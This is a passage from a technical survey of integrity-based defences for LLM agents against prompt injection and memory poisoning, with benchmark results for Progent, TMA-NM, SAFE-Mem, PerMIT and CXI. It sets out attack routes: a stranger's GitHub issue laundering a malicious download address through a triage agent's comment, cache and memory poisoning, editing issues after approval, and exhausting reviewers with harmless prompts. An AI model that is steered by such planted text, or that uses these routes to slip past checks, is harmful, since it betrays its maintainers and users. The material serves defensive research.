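Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, a run can only lose permissions, much as under the low-watermark policy a subject's level can only go down.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests the researchers approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the results did not depend on the solver's guarantee. Most of the reduction came from the initial policy, which lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% even with updates switched off. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few updates to check.

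*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile tool results may lead Progent to loosen its own policy. The solver addresses the second problem only if a person or a setting rejects harmful expansions of the policy. For an unattended run, the safe setting is to reject every expansion.

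Progent also relies on a benign user request, so in an event-started run, the policy model, like CaMeL's planner, should receive the maintainers' instructions without the payload. Maintainers can add fixed rules, which Progent checks before the model's policy. Shi and colleagues state that the combination never allows more than the fixed rules do, but their published algorithm doesn't ensure this, because the model's policy applies to any call the fixed rules don't mention. To rule out `write_file`, maintainers must forbid it explicitly.

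Narisetty and colleagues interpret Progent and similar systems using the low-watermark version of Biba's model, in which a run that has read untrusted text may not authorise a high-integrity action. Progent only approximates this restriction, because its rules check tool names and arguments but not where an argument's text came from. If a policy allows changes to the documentation, a run can copy a stranger's text straight into it. A monitor with access only to tool calls also can't determine how the model produced an argument. FIDES's context labels avoid that problem by assuming that everything the model has read affected the argument.

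### LaunchSafe's test with a small model

Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download and run. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments with every attack task in that environment, and ran the whole test three times. Qwen2.5-7B also wrote Progent's policies.

They also wrote an adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind. It presented the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, to get the policy model to permit it. The table gives percentages averaged over the three runs. The last two columns show the share of user tasks the agent completed under the standard attack.

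| Environment | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent | Adaptive attacks, Progent | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Office | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

Progent clearly reduced successful attacks, even with a weak model writing the policies. However, the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls for each. In the office environment, no attack worked even without a defence, so Progent prevented no attacks there, but it halved the agent's usefulness. Excluding that environment, the average attack rates would be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

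The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one overall, more because of the attack's design than because of Progent. The researchers think the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to carry out the instruction. The small spread between the three runs shows the result is repeatable on these tasks, with this model and this wording. It doesn't set an upper limit on what a better attacker could achieve, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge.

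### Harder tasks and stronger attacks

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published a few months earlier, shows Progent's drawbacks more clearly. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and everyday errands, and take about seven steps on average. In each task, the agent has to follow a helpful instruction it finds along the way, much as a triage agent has to follow reproduction steps. The researchers also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which makes the test a fair model of unattended runs.

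With GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53.3% to 6.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share fell from 51.7% to 25.0%. Li and colleagues found that the policy model assigned permissions poorly when there were many tools, and that its mistakes built up until Progent blocked almost everything useful; a low attack rate means little in that case. AgentDyn used one fixed attack template, so it doesn't test resistance to an attacker who adapts.

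*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) supplied such an attacker. A strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads a ranked list of earlier injections, works out why some succeeded and writes a new one. It repeats this six times for each attack goal. Against an undefended agent based on GPT-4o mini, 52.4% of the attacks succeeded. PIGuard, a filter meant to recognise injected text, had blocked all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but 28.0% of the new ones got through. Progent held the attack success rate to 7.7% and lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points. That reduction is much smaller than on AgentDyn, probably because AgentDojo's tasks are simpler.

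Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user had left open. Without a defence, the standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when outside content determined the action itself, as in "do everything on my to-do list". For more specific requests, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. With Progent, the rate was at most 11% for every kind of task, largely because its policies for open-ended requests often allowed only reading. An instruction like "deal with new bug reports" is similarly open-ended, so an operator who relies on a model to write the policy may get an agent that is safe but can't reply to anyone.

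These results are good evidence that fixed checks on tool calls resist clever wording better than filters do. They don't show how well Progent would withstand a determined attacker. LaunchSafe's attack accounted for the defence but used a single handwritten template, while AutoDojo's attacker improved its wording without knowing which defence it faced. An attacker that knew the defence and could also improve its wording might do better.

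### Meta's Rule of Two

Some operators will want a rule that they can apply without ranking objects or writing policies. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- the agent processes untrustworthy input,
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data,
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change state or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. A triage agent reads strangers' issues and posts comments, so without supervision it can't have access to private data or sensitive systems. The agent in the GitLost attack had all three properties, so the rule would have caught the leak, which Biba's integrity rules allow.

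The rule is coarser than Biba's no-write-up rule because it treats all changes alike, whether the agent posts a comment or edits the main branch. It stops a triage agent from editing a public project's code only if the operator considers the repository a "sensitive system". An operator who thinks only of private data might conclude that the agent complies. No-write-up blocks the edit because the main branch has a higher integrity level than the run.

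Meta allows an agent to exchange one property for another during a session. For example, it may browse the web and later gain access to internal systems if it permanently loses the ability to communicate. This resembles the low-watermark policy, since what the agent has already read restricts what it may do next. Meta concedes that the rule fits badly with background processes, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Most event-started runs are background processes.

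### Harm within the permitted actions

A run that obeys every rule can still do harm. The triage agent's comment goes into a level-0 thread, but it appears under the project's account, and readers may trust it more than they would the stranger whose text shaped it. GitHub's *Under the hood* gives objectionable links and pointless issues that overwhelm maintainers as examples. GitHub's output cleaning removes links to unapproved sites, but it can't determine whether advice to delete a configuration file is sound. The specification accepts this risk and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

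Wrong labels can also do harm. If a stranger's text causes the agent to label a report of a serious security hole as a question, maintainers may not look at it for weeks. An agent with permission to close issues could close a valid report as a duplicate. Maintainers can reverse both mistakes, but only if they notice them. Comments are harder to take back, because GitHub emails them to everyone following the thread.

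Shi and colleagues exclude attacks of this kind from Progent's scope, and they dropped two AgentDojo tasks in which an attacker steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that someone who controls the source could change the information, and that a person would be deceived too. Similarly, a stranger can report a convincing but invented bug, and an accurate summary of the report will mislead the maintainers even if it contains no injection.

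Limits on quantity apply to each run, so an attacker who opens fifty issues may get fifty comments. The operator also pays for the agent in each run and, by default, for the detection model. A defence that multiplies model calls raises this cost. At LaunchSafe's ratio, each issue, which is free to open, would trigger about fifteen times as many calls as before. Keeping credentials away from the agent doesn't fully protect the budget. GitHub holds the model's key in a separate proxy, but warns that the proxy isn't a barrier against code already running in the agent's container. A hijacked agent that can't read the key may therefore still be able to spend money with it. A cap on runs and a spending limit at the model provider limit the loss regardless of what the attacker writes.

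## Comments, memory and follow-on runs that carry untrusted text forward

The limits on a run end with the run, but the text it wrote remains as a comment, a cached file or a note in an agent's memory. If nothing records the integrity level of the run that wrote the text, the platform has to assign the text a level some other way, usually from the name of the account that saved it.

Biba's proof requires that a comment rank no higher than the run that wrote it, so his guarantee depends on the level the platform records for the comment. If a level-0 run writes a comment and the platform records it at level 2, the stranger's text can reach higher-level files even if every later access passes its check.

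### One comment and two runs

Suppose a stranger opens issue 482, reports that the project's installer fails, and recommends a new download address that he controls.

1. The triage agent starts at level 0 and reads the issue. It posts a comment saying that the address in `install.sh` is out of date and that the one in the report should replace it, and it repeats the new address. The thread is also at level 0, so the comment breaks no rule.
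2. That night, a clock starts a coding agent that turns the triage agent's diagnoses into pull requests. These merge automatically if the tests pass. The maintainers have set the agent's minimum level to `approved`, one of the two levels GitHub recommends for agents that change code.
3. The coding agent goes through the day's issue numbers and requests the comments on each. The filter removes what strangers wrote and keeps the triage agent's comment.
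4. The coding agent puts the stranger's address into `install.sh`.

An accurate summary of the report is enough for this to work, even if the triage agent hasn't been hijacked. The comment reads like a colleague's note and contains no suspicious command for a detector to find.

Correct labels would have prevented the change. If the comment had been labeled level 0, strict integrity would have blocked the read at step 3. The low-watermark policy would have allowed the read but lowered the coding agent to level 0, so the agent could not have changed the main branch.

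### The rank of GitHub's own bots

A workflow that uses the repository's own token posts under the account name `github-actions`. In one version of its reference page on integrity filtering, GitHub ranks recognised bots "such as dependabot and github-actions" as `approved`, the same level as a maintainer. The only example in another version is Dependabot, which proposes updates to the software a project uses. GitHub Next describes a built-in list of trusted bots, which operators can extend. Under these rules, the triage agent's comment ranks as level 2, although a level-0 run wrote it.

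All the workflows in a project that post with the repository's token share the name `github-actions`, so you can't tell from the name what the workflow that wrote a comment had read. Trusting a bot by name makes sense when the bot is one program with one job.

GitHub's published rules don't correct this automatically, because none of them involves checking which run wrote a comment. By default, each comment ends with a footer that identifies the workflow and the run. A guard could use that footer to find the run's minimum level and rank the comment no higher.

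Pull requests and issues that the triage agent opens have the same problem. A pull request from one of the project's own branches would rank as `approved` even without the rule for bots. An author can also set threat detection to warn instead of block. According to GitHub, a flagged comment then still appears, with a caution notice. The account name would still make it `approved`.

Maintainers can correct the rank by hand or avoid the problem through configuration, though each method has a drawback.

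| Correction | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Add a thumbs-down to the comment, which lowers it to `none` | The operator must switch this feature on, and a maintainer must react before the next run |
| Put `github-actions` on the block list | Hides every workflow's comments from the agent |
| Raise the coding agent's minimum to `merged` | Hides all issues and comments, including maintainers' |
| Post the triage agent's comments through a separate GitHub App | The app's comments have their own author, whose rank the operator has to check |

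The separate app is probably the best of these, because it gives low-integrity text an author that the filter can distinguish. It wouldn't help in a private repository, where everything ranks as `approved`.

### Caches that one run leaves for the next

GitHub Actions has a cache where a run can save files, such as downloaded libraries, for later runs to reuse. GitHub used to let every run write to this cache, including runs that outsiders could start. An attacker who took over such a run could plant a file in the main branch's cache. A trusted run would later restore the file and execute the attacker's code with access to the trusted run's secrets.

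GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (June 2026) announced a fix that gives a run read-only access to the main branch's cache if people other than collaborators can trigger its event. This is a no-write-up rule that takes the run's integrity level from its trigger. Scheduled runs can still write to the cache, including a nightly run that reads strangers' issues.

GitHub Agentic Workflows use the same cache for "cache memory", a folder of plain files that an agent can read and write and that carries over to its next run. For example, GitHub describes jsweep, a scheduled agent that tidies one JavaScript file a day and keeps a list of the files it has finished.

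GitHub added integrity levels to cache memory on March 29, 2026. The folder now has a separate branch for each of four levels, from `merged` down to `none`. GitHub's *Cache Memory* explains that before an agent starts, the software merges the notes of all higher levels into the run's own branch, and the higher level wins any conflict. Afterwards, it saves the agent's changes only to the run's own branch. The coding agent at `approved` therefore never sees notes from a triage agent at `none`, while the triage agent can read the coding agent's. (The March announcement describes the direction of reading the wrong way round.)

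These branches have three weaknesses. First, a run's level is the minimum its author set for the filter, regardless of what the run read. If the workflow's prompt includes a stranger's issue, a run with a minimum of `approved` still saves its notes about that issue as `approved`.

Runs at the same level also share their notes. According to a security report on GitHub, an attacker who can trigger one run at `none` can plant instructions and programs that the agent will find in every later run. Since the June change, a run that an outsider starts directly probably can't save such notes, because cache memory depends on the same cache. A scheduled triage run could still save them.

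The third weakness concerns files from before March, which have no labels. Their origin is unknown, according to GitHub's specification, yet the software imports any it finds as `merged`, the highest level. The last search key in the specification is the prefix `memory-`, which the old cache names share, even though the specification says old caches will never match the new keys. Importing the files as `none` would have been safer.

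In April 2026 GitHub closed another channel between runs by tightening how it cleans agents' output. A plainly written diagnosis still passes through unchanged.

### Labels on long-term memory

Many personal assistants and coding agents also have a long-term memory. The harness stores notes from one session and puts the relevant ones into the model's context days or weeks later. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways for an untrusted note to lose its origin:

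- the agent summarises it in its own words,
- a trusted tool returns an outsider's text,
- several planted copies look like independent confirmation.

In the triage example, the agent's comment is a summary, and the coding agent then receives it from a trusted tool.

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling every stored item with who produced it, where the agent may use it, which sources it came from and how much authority it has. Tool results and web pages have the lowest authority, and the owner's messages have the highest. A note based on several sources gets the lowest authority among them, as under Biba's low-watermark policy. ClawMMU also counts the model as a source with the lowest authority, because an injection can affect anything the model writes. Every note the model writes therefore starts with the lowest authority, even if it draws only on reviewed code,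 and only the owner can raise that.

ClawMMU also handles sources later found to be malicious. If the maintainers discover that issue 482 was an attack, deleting it won't remove the summaries and saved copies agents made from it. Each source therefore has a counter that starts at 0, and every note stores the counters of all its sources. Revoking the issue raises its counter to 1. When an agent later retrieves a summary that recorded 0, the harness detects the mismatch and no longer trusts the summary's label.

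If an agent's operator restores a checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's earlier state) from before the revocation, the summary stays invalid because the current counters are stored outside the checkpoints. GitHub's cache memory has a cruder mechanism. If maintainers block the stranger, the workflow's filter policy changes, and its next run is supposed to start without any of the old notes.

Hu and colleagues have not yet built ClawMMU, so there are no measurements. Revocation would also come too late to prevent any action an agent had already taken.

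### Origin-bound memory

Louck built and tested a system called TMA-NM. When the harness stores an item, TMA-NM fixes the item's authority according to the channel it arrived through. Anything derived from untrusted text remains untrusted. If untrusted memory supplies an important value for an action, such as the recipient of a payment, the action needs either support from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action.

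The proof covers a simplified model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. A program checked all 3,270 reachable states and found none in which untrusted memory caused such an action without the required support. Louck also used the program to check that no single step can break the safety condition, but argued by hand that the result extends to memories of any size.

All of this assumes that the harness records each item's origin correctly. A harness that used GitHub's rank for `github-actions` would record the wrong origin for the triage agent's first comment.

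Louck then tested eight models from six vendors. Without a defence, planted memories led the models to take the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised their origin. With TMA-NM, no attack succeeded in 192 trials of each type, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.0%. Half the attacks on Mem0, a widely available memory system, succeeded without TMA-NM, and none succeeded when TMA-NM ran on top of it.

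In the same tests, a defence modelled on CaMeL and FIDES did no better than no defence. Louck's version assumes that stored memory is clean, so the result is weak evidence of how those systems perform within a run. It does show that this kind of defence can fail in later runs if nobody stores its labels when a run ends.

TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action supported by two trusted sources. It held back every other legitimate action until the user approved it, but nobody may be available to do that during an unattended run.

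### SAFE-Mem's limits on how an agent uses a claim

A stranger's report can be useful as a record of what the stranger said, even if nobody should act on it. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, therefore label each stored claim with its kind as well as its authority. The kinds, from weakest to strongest, are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. A claim's effective level is

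level = min(kind, authority).

SAFE-Mem treats text from a web page or document only as a description. If a stranger's issue says "Agents may skip the signature check", SAFE-Mem treats that as a description of what the issue said, even though it is worded as a permission. An agent can use it to answer "What did the reporter suggest?" but not "Am I allowed to skip the check?"

Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem on MPBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents' memories. They scored 2,999 attacks and 249 cases in which the user explicitly asked the agent to remember something. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of those cases in which the agent later gave the right information.

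| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, TMA-NM | Attacks, SAFE-Mem | Recall, no defence | Recall, TMA-NM | Recall, SAFE-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 75.9 | 9.6 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.8 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 79.5 | 9.6 | 85.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 71.5 | 2.4 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 78.3 | 2.0 | 83.1 |

The recall figures for TMA-NM differ greatly from Louck's results because the two tests measure different things. Louck's design blocks actions but lets untrusted memory influence answers. In MPBench, a misleading answer counts as a successful attack, so Li and colleagues used a stricter version of TMA-NM that withholds everything derived from outside text. When they restricted only important values, as Louck does, 39.4% of attacks succeeded.

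The paper also proves that an outside claim that the user hasn't endorsed can never serve a request that needs more than a description. But a language model decides what each request needs. It classed about 3% of the attack requests on GPT-5.6-terra and 9% on GPT-4o mini as needing only a description, and the proof doesn't cover those cases.

SAFE-Mem also records whom a claim's authority covers, which matters when several people share a memory. In a test with hospital records, one user planted notes to make the agent retrieve the wrong patient's data for another user. The agent wrote code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of that code from running. Without the check on whom the authority covered, 44.4% of the attacks ran.

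As with FIDES, the harness must not paste the payload into the user's message, because SAFE-Mem would then give the stranger's text enough authority for permissions.

### PerMIT's confirmation gate

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps untrusted memory behind references and a quarantined model, much as FIDES does with untrusted tool results. Before the agent can read a stored item or use it in a sensitive action, a person or another model must see the item's exact text and source and accept it.

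Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified proofs of two properties for a single user's memory. The first is that every argument of a sensitive tool call is either something the user typed or a value that somebody accepted for that tool. The second is that untrusted memory can affect the agent only through what the gate shows. If two runs have the same user input, starting state and random choices but different untrusted memories, the main model behaves identically in both as long as the gate displays the same things and gets the same decisions.

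These proofs cover runs of any length, unlike Louck's machine-checked result. They assume that source labels are correct, and they don't show that whoever operates the gate makes good decisions. Once a person has accepted a value for a tool, the agent may reuse it with that tool for a different purpose.

The researchers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark whose attacks plant a dormant instruction in one session and trigger it in a later one. With a common type of searchable memory and no defence, the attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10% against GLM-5, 80% against Kimi K2.5 and 20% against GPT-5.4. With PerMIT and a model checking each request at the gate, none succeeded.

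The test is weak evidence of how well the gate's operator resists deception, because even a gate that accepted everything let through at most 10% of attacks. The published attack rates are all multiples of five, which suggests only about twenty attempts per setting. With zero successes in twenty attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. Jiang and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt their wording to the model at the gate.

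PerMIT's effect on usefulness varied by model. When each model checked its own requests, three of the models had a higher combined score for seven abilities than with the undefended memory, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 99 to 79.

### Stored data drifts downwards

Under a low-watermark rule, a stored item's level can fall but never rise. If an agent keeps one file of notes and rewrites it on every run, the file's level is the lowest level of anything those runs have read. If each run has an independent 10% chance of reading something from a stranger, the probability that the file is still above level 0 after thirty runs is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

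Operating systems recovered from lowered integrity levels because users kept starting new programs, but an agent's memory is supposed to last. Labelling each note separately, as SAFE-Mem does, or keeping a separate store for each level, as GitHub does, prevents one stranger's report from lowering the level of all the other notes. An agent can also discard its notes about the source code and write new ones from the main branch. These measures don't help with information that originally came from the stranger.

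How much these defenses interfere with normal use depends on how much useful information arrives with outside text. When Louck removed every way of raising an item's authority, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. The loss was far greater on MPBench, where most of what users asked the agent to remember came with a web page, an email or a document. In the hospital test, the strict version of TMA-NM removed 70.4% of the memories that ordinary questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

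PerMIT reduces the work of approving items by letting users share their decisions. In a simulated community of 120 people, sharing reduced the approvals each person had to give by 38%. In a separate test with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted injections received enough approvals for general use. But all the agents in a community used the same family of models, and the researchers' simulations show that the risk rises when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

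If a small project's labels are correct, the coding agent can't use the triage agent's diagnosis of issue 482 to change the main branch until an authorized person has checked and accepted it. A small project has fewer people to share this work.

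## How untrusted content can be raised to a higher level

A usable integrity system needs endorsement, the authorised raising of an object's level. If issue 482 is right that the project's installer points to a dead download address, the maintainers want it to lead to a fix even though a stranger wrote it, and they will eventually switch off a system that never allows such fixes. LOMAC provided endorsement for downloaded updates, and GitHub provides it for merged code. Endorsement is also an obvious target for attackers, because a stranger who can influence it doesn't have to break any other rule.

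### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney made endorsement an ordinary part of their model in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They started from bookkeeping, where a company keeps its accounts correct by letting employees change them only in prescribed ways.

The model divides data into two classes. Constrained items, such as account balances, are data the company guarantees to be valid. Unconstrained items are everything else, including anything typed at a keyboard. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained items. A procedure that accepts unconstrained input must, for every possible value of that input, either produce valid data or reject the input.

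Clark and Wilson also require separation of duty, which means dividing a job so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, one employee orders goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises payment, so a fraudster needs a colleague's help. The system lists which procedures each user may run and which data the user may change with each one. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

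In Biba's model, any level-3 subject may change any level-3 object. Clark and Wilson restrict changes to valid data much more tightly, but they also specify how outside input can become valid. For the triage agent, a certified procedure might take a number from 1 to 6, apply the corresponding label and reject anything else. A maintainer could check that procedure in minutes. It is harder to have one person certify the procedure and another use it, because many projects have only one maintainer.

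### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

Clark and Wilson left the certifier to judge whether a procedure handles its input properly. Research on programming languages later produced an exact condition for part of that judgement. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, describe a small language that checks every endorsement before the program runs. In the notation used above for Biba's rules, a program may raise a value to level ℓ only if

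i(pc) ≥ ℓ,

where pc, short for "program counter", stands for everything that influenced whether the program reached that step. If a step runs only when a stranger's text contains the word "urgent", then i(pc) = 0 and the step can't endorse anything. *The LLMbda Calculus* applies the same idea to agents. In its language, an endorsement inside an untrusted branch still runs, but the result stays untrusted.

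*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) gives an example of a decision that an attacker controls. A service must withhold new data until an embargo ends. Its program compares the end of the embargo with the time of the request, but the requester supplies that time and can get the data early by lying about it. If the service is willing to let requesters name any time in the past, it can check that the stated time has passed before endorsing it.

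In a checked endorsement, the check reads the untrusted value, so it needs an exception to the strict rule. The exception is safe only if trusted people set the check's criteria in advance. A stranger can then pick a value that passes but can't change the criteria. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) calls an endorsement robust on similar grounds, because an attacker may be able to make it fail but can't push through a value of his choice.

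Cecchetti and colleagues add a condition they call transparent endorsement, under which a program may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Their example is a sealed-bid auction in which Bob can't see Alice's bid but can submit "Alice's bid plus one". If the auctioneer endorses that bid, Bob wins at the lowest possible price. Nonmalleable information flow combines transparent endorsement with a matching rule that keeps attackers from influencing which secrets a program releases. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) restates it as a requirement that attackers gain nothing by using secrets they can't see to alter data.

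A triage system would break the transparency rule if the quarantined model that reads a stranger's issue also had a private file in its context. The issue could ask the model to return a password from the file as the "version number", and endorsing the answer would make the password look like an ordinary trusted value. The model should therefore see nothing that the stranger couldn't. (Louck uses "transparent endorsement" differently, for the rule that untrusted data can't vouch for itself.)

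### Approval labels and reactions

A maintainer can endorse an issue with one of GitHub's approval labels, such as `human-reviewed`, or with an emoji reaction if the workflow's author has enabled reactions. By default, GitHub counts a thumbs-up or a heart as approval, and a thumbs-down or a confused face as disapproval. GitHub counts reactions only from accounts ranked `approved` or higher.

These signals can conflict, so GitHub gives them an order of precedence.

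| Signal | Resulting level | What it overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Author on the block list | `blocked` | Everything else |
| Refusal label | `none` | Trusted-user status and approval labels |
| Disapproving reaction | `none`, unless the author sets another level | Trusted-user status, approval labels and approving reactions |
| Trusted user, approval label or approving reaction | At least `approved` | The item's ordinary level |

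The table combines the reference page's list, which leaves out reactions, with GitHub Next's, which leaves out refusal labels. Neither list covers an issue with both a refusal label and a thumbs-up. But the reference page states that refusal always overrides promotion, which suggests that the agent would not see the issue at `approved`.

The order is sensibly cautious because one maintainer's objection outweighs any number of approvals. But when nobody objects, one approval is enough, so there is no separation of duty. An attacker who takes over one maintainer's account can endorse anything except a blocked user's content.

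Maintainers can also endorse an issue by accident. People often use a thumbs-up to say that they have the same problem, but a maintainer who does this also approves every instruction in the report. GitHub Next's sample configuration lists `triaged` as an approval label, and a triage agent might naturally put that label on every issue it handles. An agent allowed to do this would endorse strangers' issues before any person had read them. GitHub's issue templates can also attach labels automatically, so a template with an approval label would approve each new report as soon as it was filed.

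### Edits after approval

An approved issue has the same weakness as a merged pull request's description, because its author can still edit it and GitHub doesn't mention later edits in its rules. The stranger behind issue 482 could first report a genuine address, wait for a maintainer to check it and add the label, and then replace it with his own. Unless GitHub has an undocumented safeguard, the coding agent would read the new text at `approved`. The endorsement isn't robust, because the stranger can change the text it applies to after the maintainer has made the decision.

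Maintainers could run an ordinary workflow that removes the approval label whenever somebody edits the issue, but an agent might read the edited text in the seconds before the workflow runs. It is safer for maintainers to copy the useful part of the report into their own comment, which already ranks as `approved` and which the stranger can't edit. Pull requests are better protected because maintainers can set GitHub to withdraw an approving review when new commits arrive.

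A person can also approve an action instead of a text. In Louck's system, the user authorises a particular tool, value and amount. The authorisation includes a timestamp and a number that is never reused. The authorisation works once, and any change to the value cancels it. PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, has reusable approvals that last as long as the system keeps its copy of the value.

Commercial coding agents often allow even broader approvals. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let users approve an action once or grant a permission for the session or longer. A long-lasting permission covers calls that the agent hasn't proposed yet. A developer might grant it while the agent is reading reviewed code, and it would still apply after the agent opened a stranger's issue.

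The person approving also needs to see what the action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, and that some ask only whether to allow "this action". A raw command may not show what will run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. A user who approves that command approves whatever the script contains, which could include changes from a stranger's pull request. If the agent writes the explanation in the prompt, a hijacked agent can describe the action falsely.

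### Evidence on approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic also paid for an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 professional testers work on a coding task, and at one point replaced the text of a permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

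The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might do better with their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces these prompts. But these facts don't explain the fall within a session as easily, and an attacker could exploit that fall. A stranger who can make an agent ask for approval could open fifty harmless issues before the malicious one. This can make the maintainer read the final request less carefully, even though it doesn't change what the maintainer knows about that request.

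Reviews of agents' code show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people who had each reviewed several. Approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points from the reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human programmers' pull requests fell in the same projects and period, and the typical size of the agents' pull requests stayed the same. The reviewers may have become less careful, as the paper suggests. They may also have learned to give agents jobs that agents do well, which would justify more approvals.

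Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 problem reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31.

People seem to pay more attention when they are asked less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. This shows that they read plans, but not how well they spot attacks, since they may reject a plan because they want something else. For issue 482, a maintainer would do better to review one pull request in the morning than to answer a prompt for each command that produced it.

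### Typed values with one destination

Maintainers can avoid most approvals if only narrow values pass from untrusted text to the trusted part of the system. A quarantined model can extract such a value, but something else has to decide whether to trust it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system in which ordinary software makes that decision just before a tool call runs.

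CXI labels each field of the call separately. Untrusted text can supply a protected field only through a typed release, which is a value that trusted code has put into a standard form, checked and approved for one destination. For example, if an issue names `install.sh`, the code checks that the path is inside the repository and permitted by the policy. The path may then fill the call's `file_path` field, but it may not determine which tool is called or fill the field that records whether somebody approved the action, even if it would look valid there.

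For issue 482, the fields of a correction might have these sources.

| Part of the action | Where its value may come from |
|---|---|
| Tool and operation | The maintainers' workflow file |
| File to change | The issue, after a check against the repository |
| New download address | The project's own list of official addresses |
| Explanation in the pull request | The issue, quoted as text with no authority |
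| Permission to make the change now | A single-use permission under the maintainers' policy |

The stranger can lead the agent to the faulty file but can't supply the replacement address. If another agent later reads the quoted explanation, CXI treats it as untrusted again. This would have prevented the problem with the triage agent's comment. The separate permission to act matters for event-started runs because without it a stranger could make the agent repeat a legitimate change many times.

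Some payloads don't fit into a narrow type. A patch that fixes a bug has to depend on the bug report, so CXI works out exactly what the patch would change and sends that change to a validator for authorisation. It then records the repository's state, the files and the action together. If any of these changes after validation, the action can't run. GitHub's approval labels aren't tied to a specific state and action in this way.

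Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 coding tasks. The agents safely completed 231 (about 58%). In 73 cases the system couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 nothing authorised the change, and in 35 the authorised change didn't solve the task. No action ran without the required authority, but a harmful action could still have run, because a bad patch that the validator accepted would count as authorised.

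Checking a value's form isn't enough, because an attacker can easily write a well-formed file path or the word "approved". In a second test, across 192 cases, a check of only the call's structure let untrusted text fill protected fields and reach execution every time. CXI blocked all of these attempts and still allowed the legitimate calls.

Typed values meet the condition on endorsement if trusted people control both the list of acceptable values and the data that the check consults. Checking that a software package exists in a public registry does not meet this condition, because anyone can publish a package there. Checking that a web address is well-formed does not meet it either, because an attacker's address can also be well-formed. Writing these checks takes care. In his first audit of his own policies, Santos-Grueiro examined 149 fields and found 18 faults, half of them serious, including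 approvals in free text and checks that did not limit the destination.

Typed values don't help when untrusted text defines the whole task, because no trusted list can show which values are acceptable. This happens, for example, when an agent reproduces a bug from a stranger's steps.

### Agreement between independent sources

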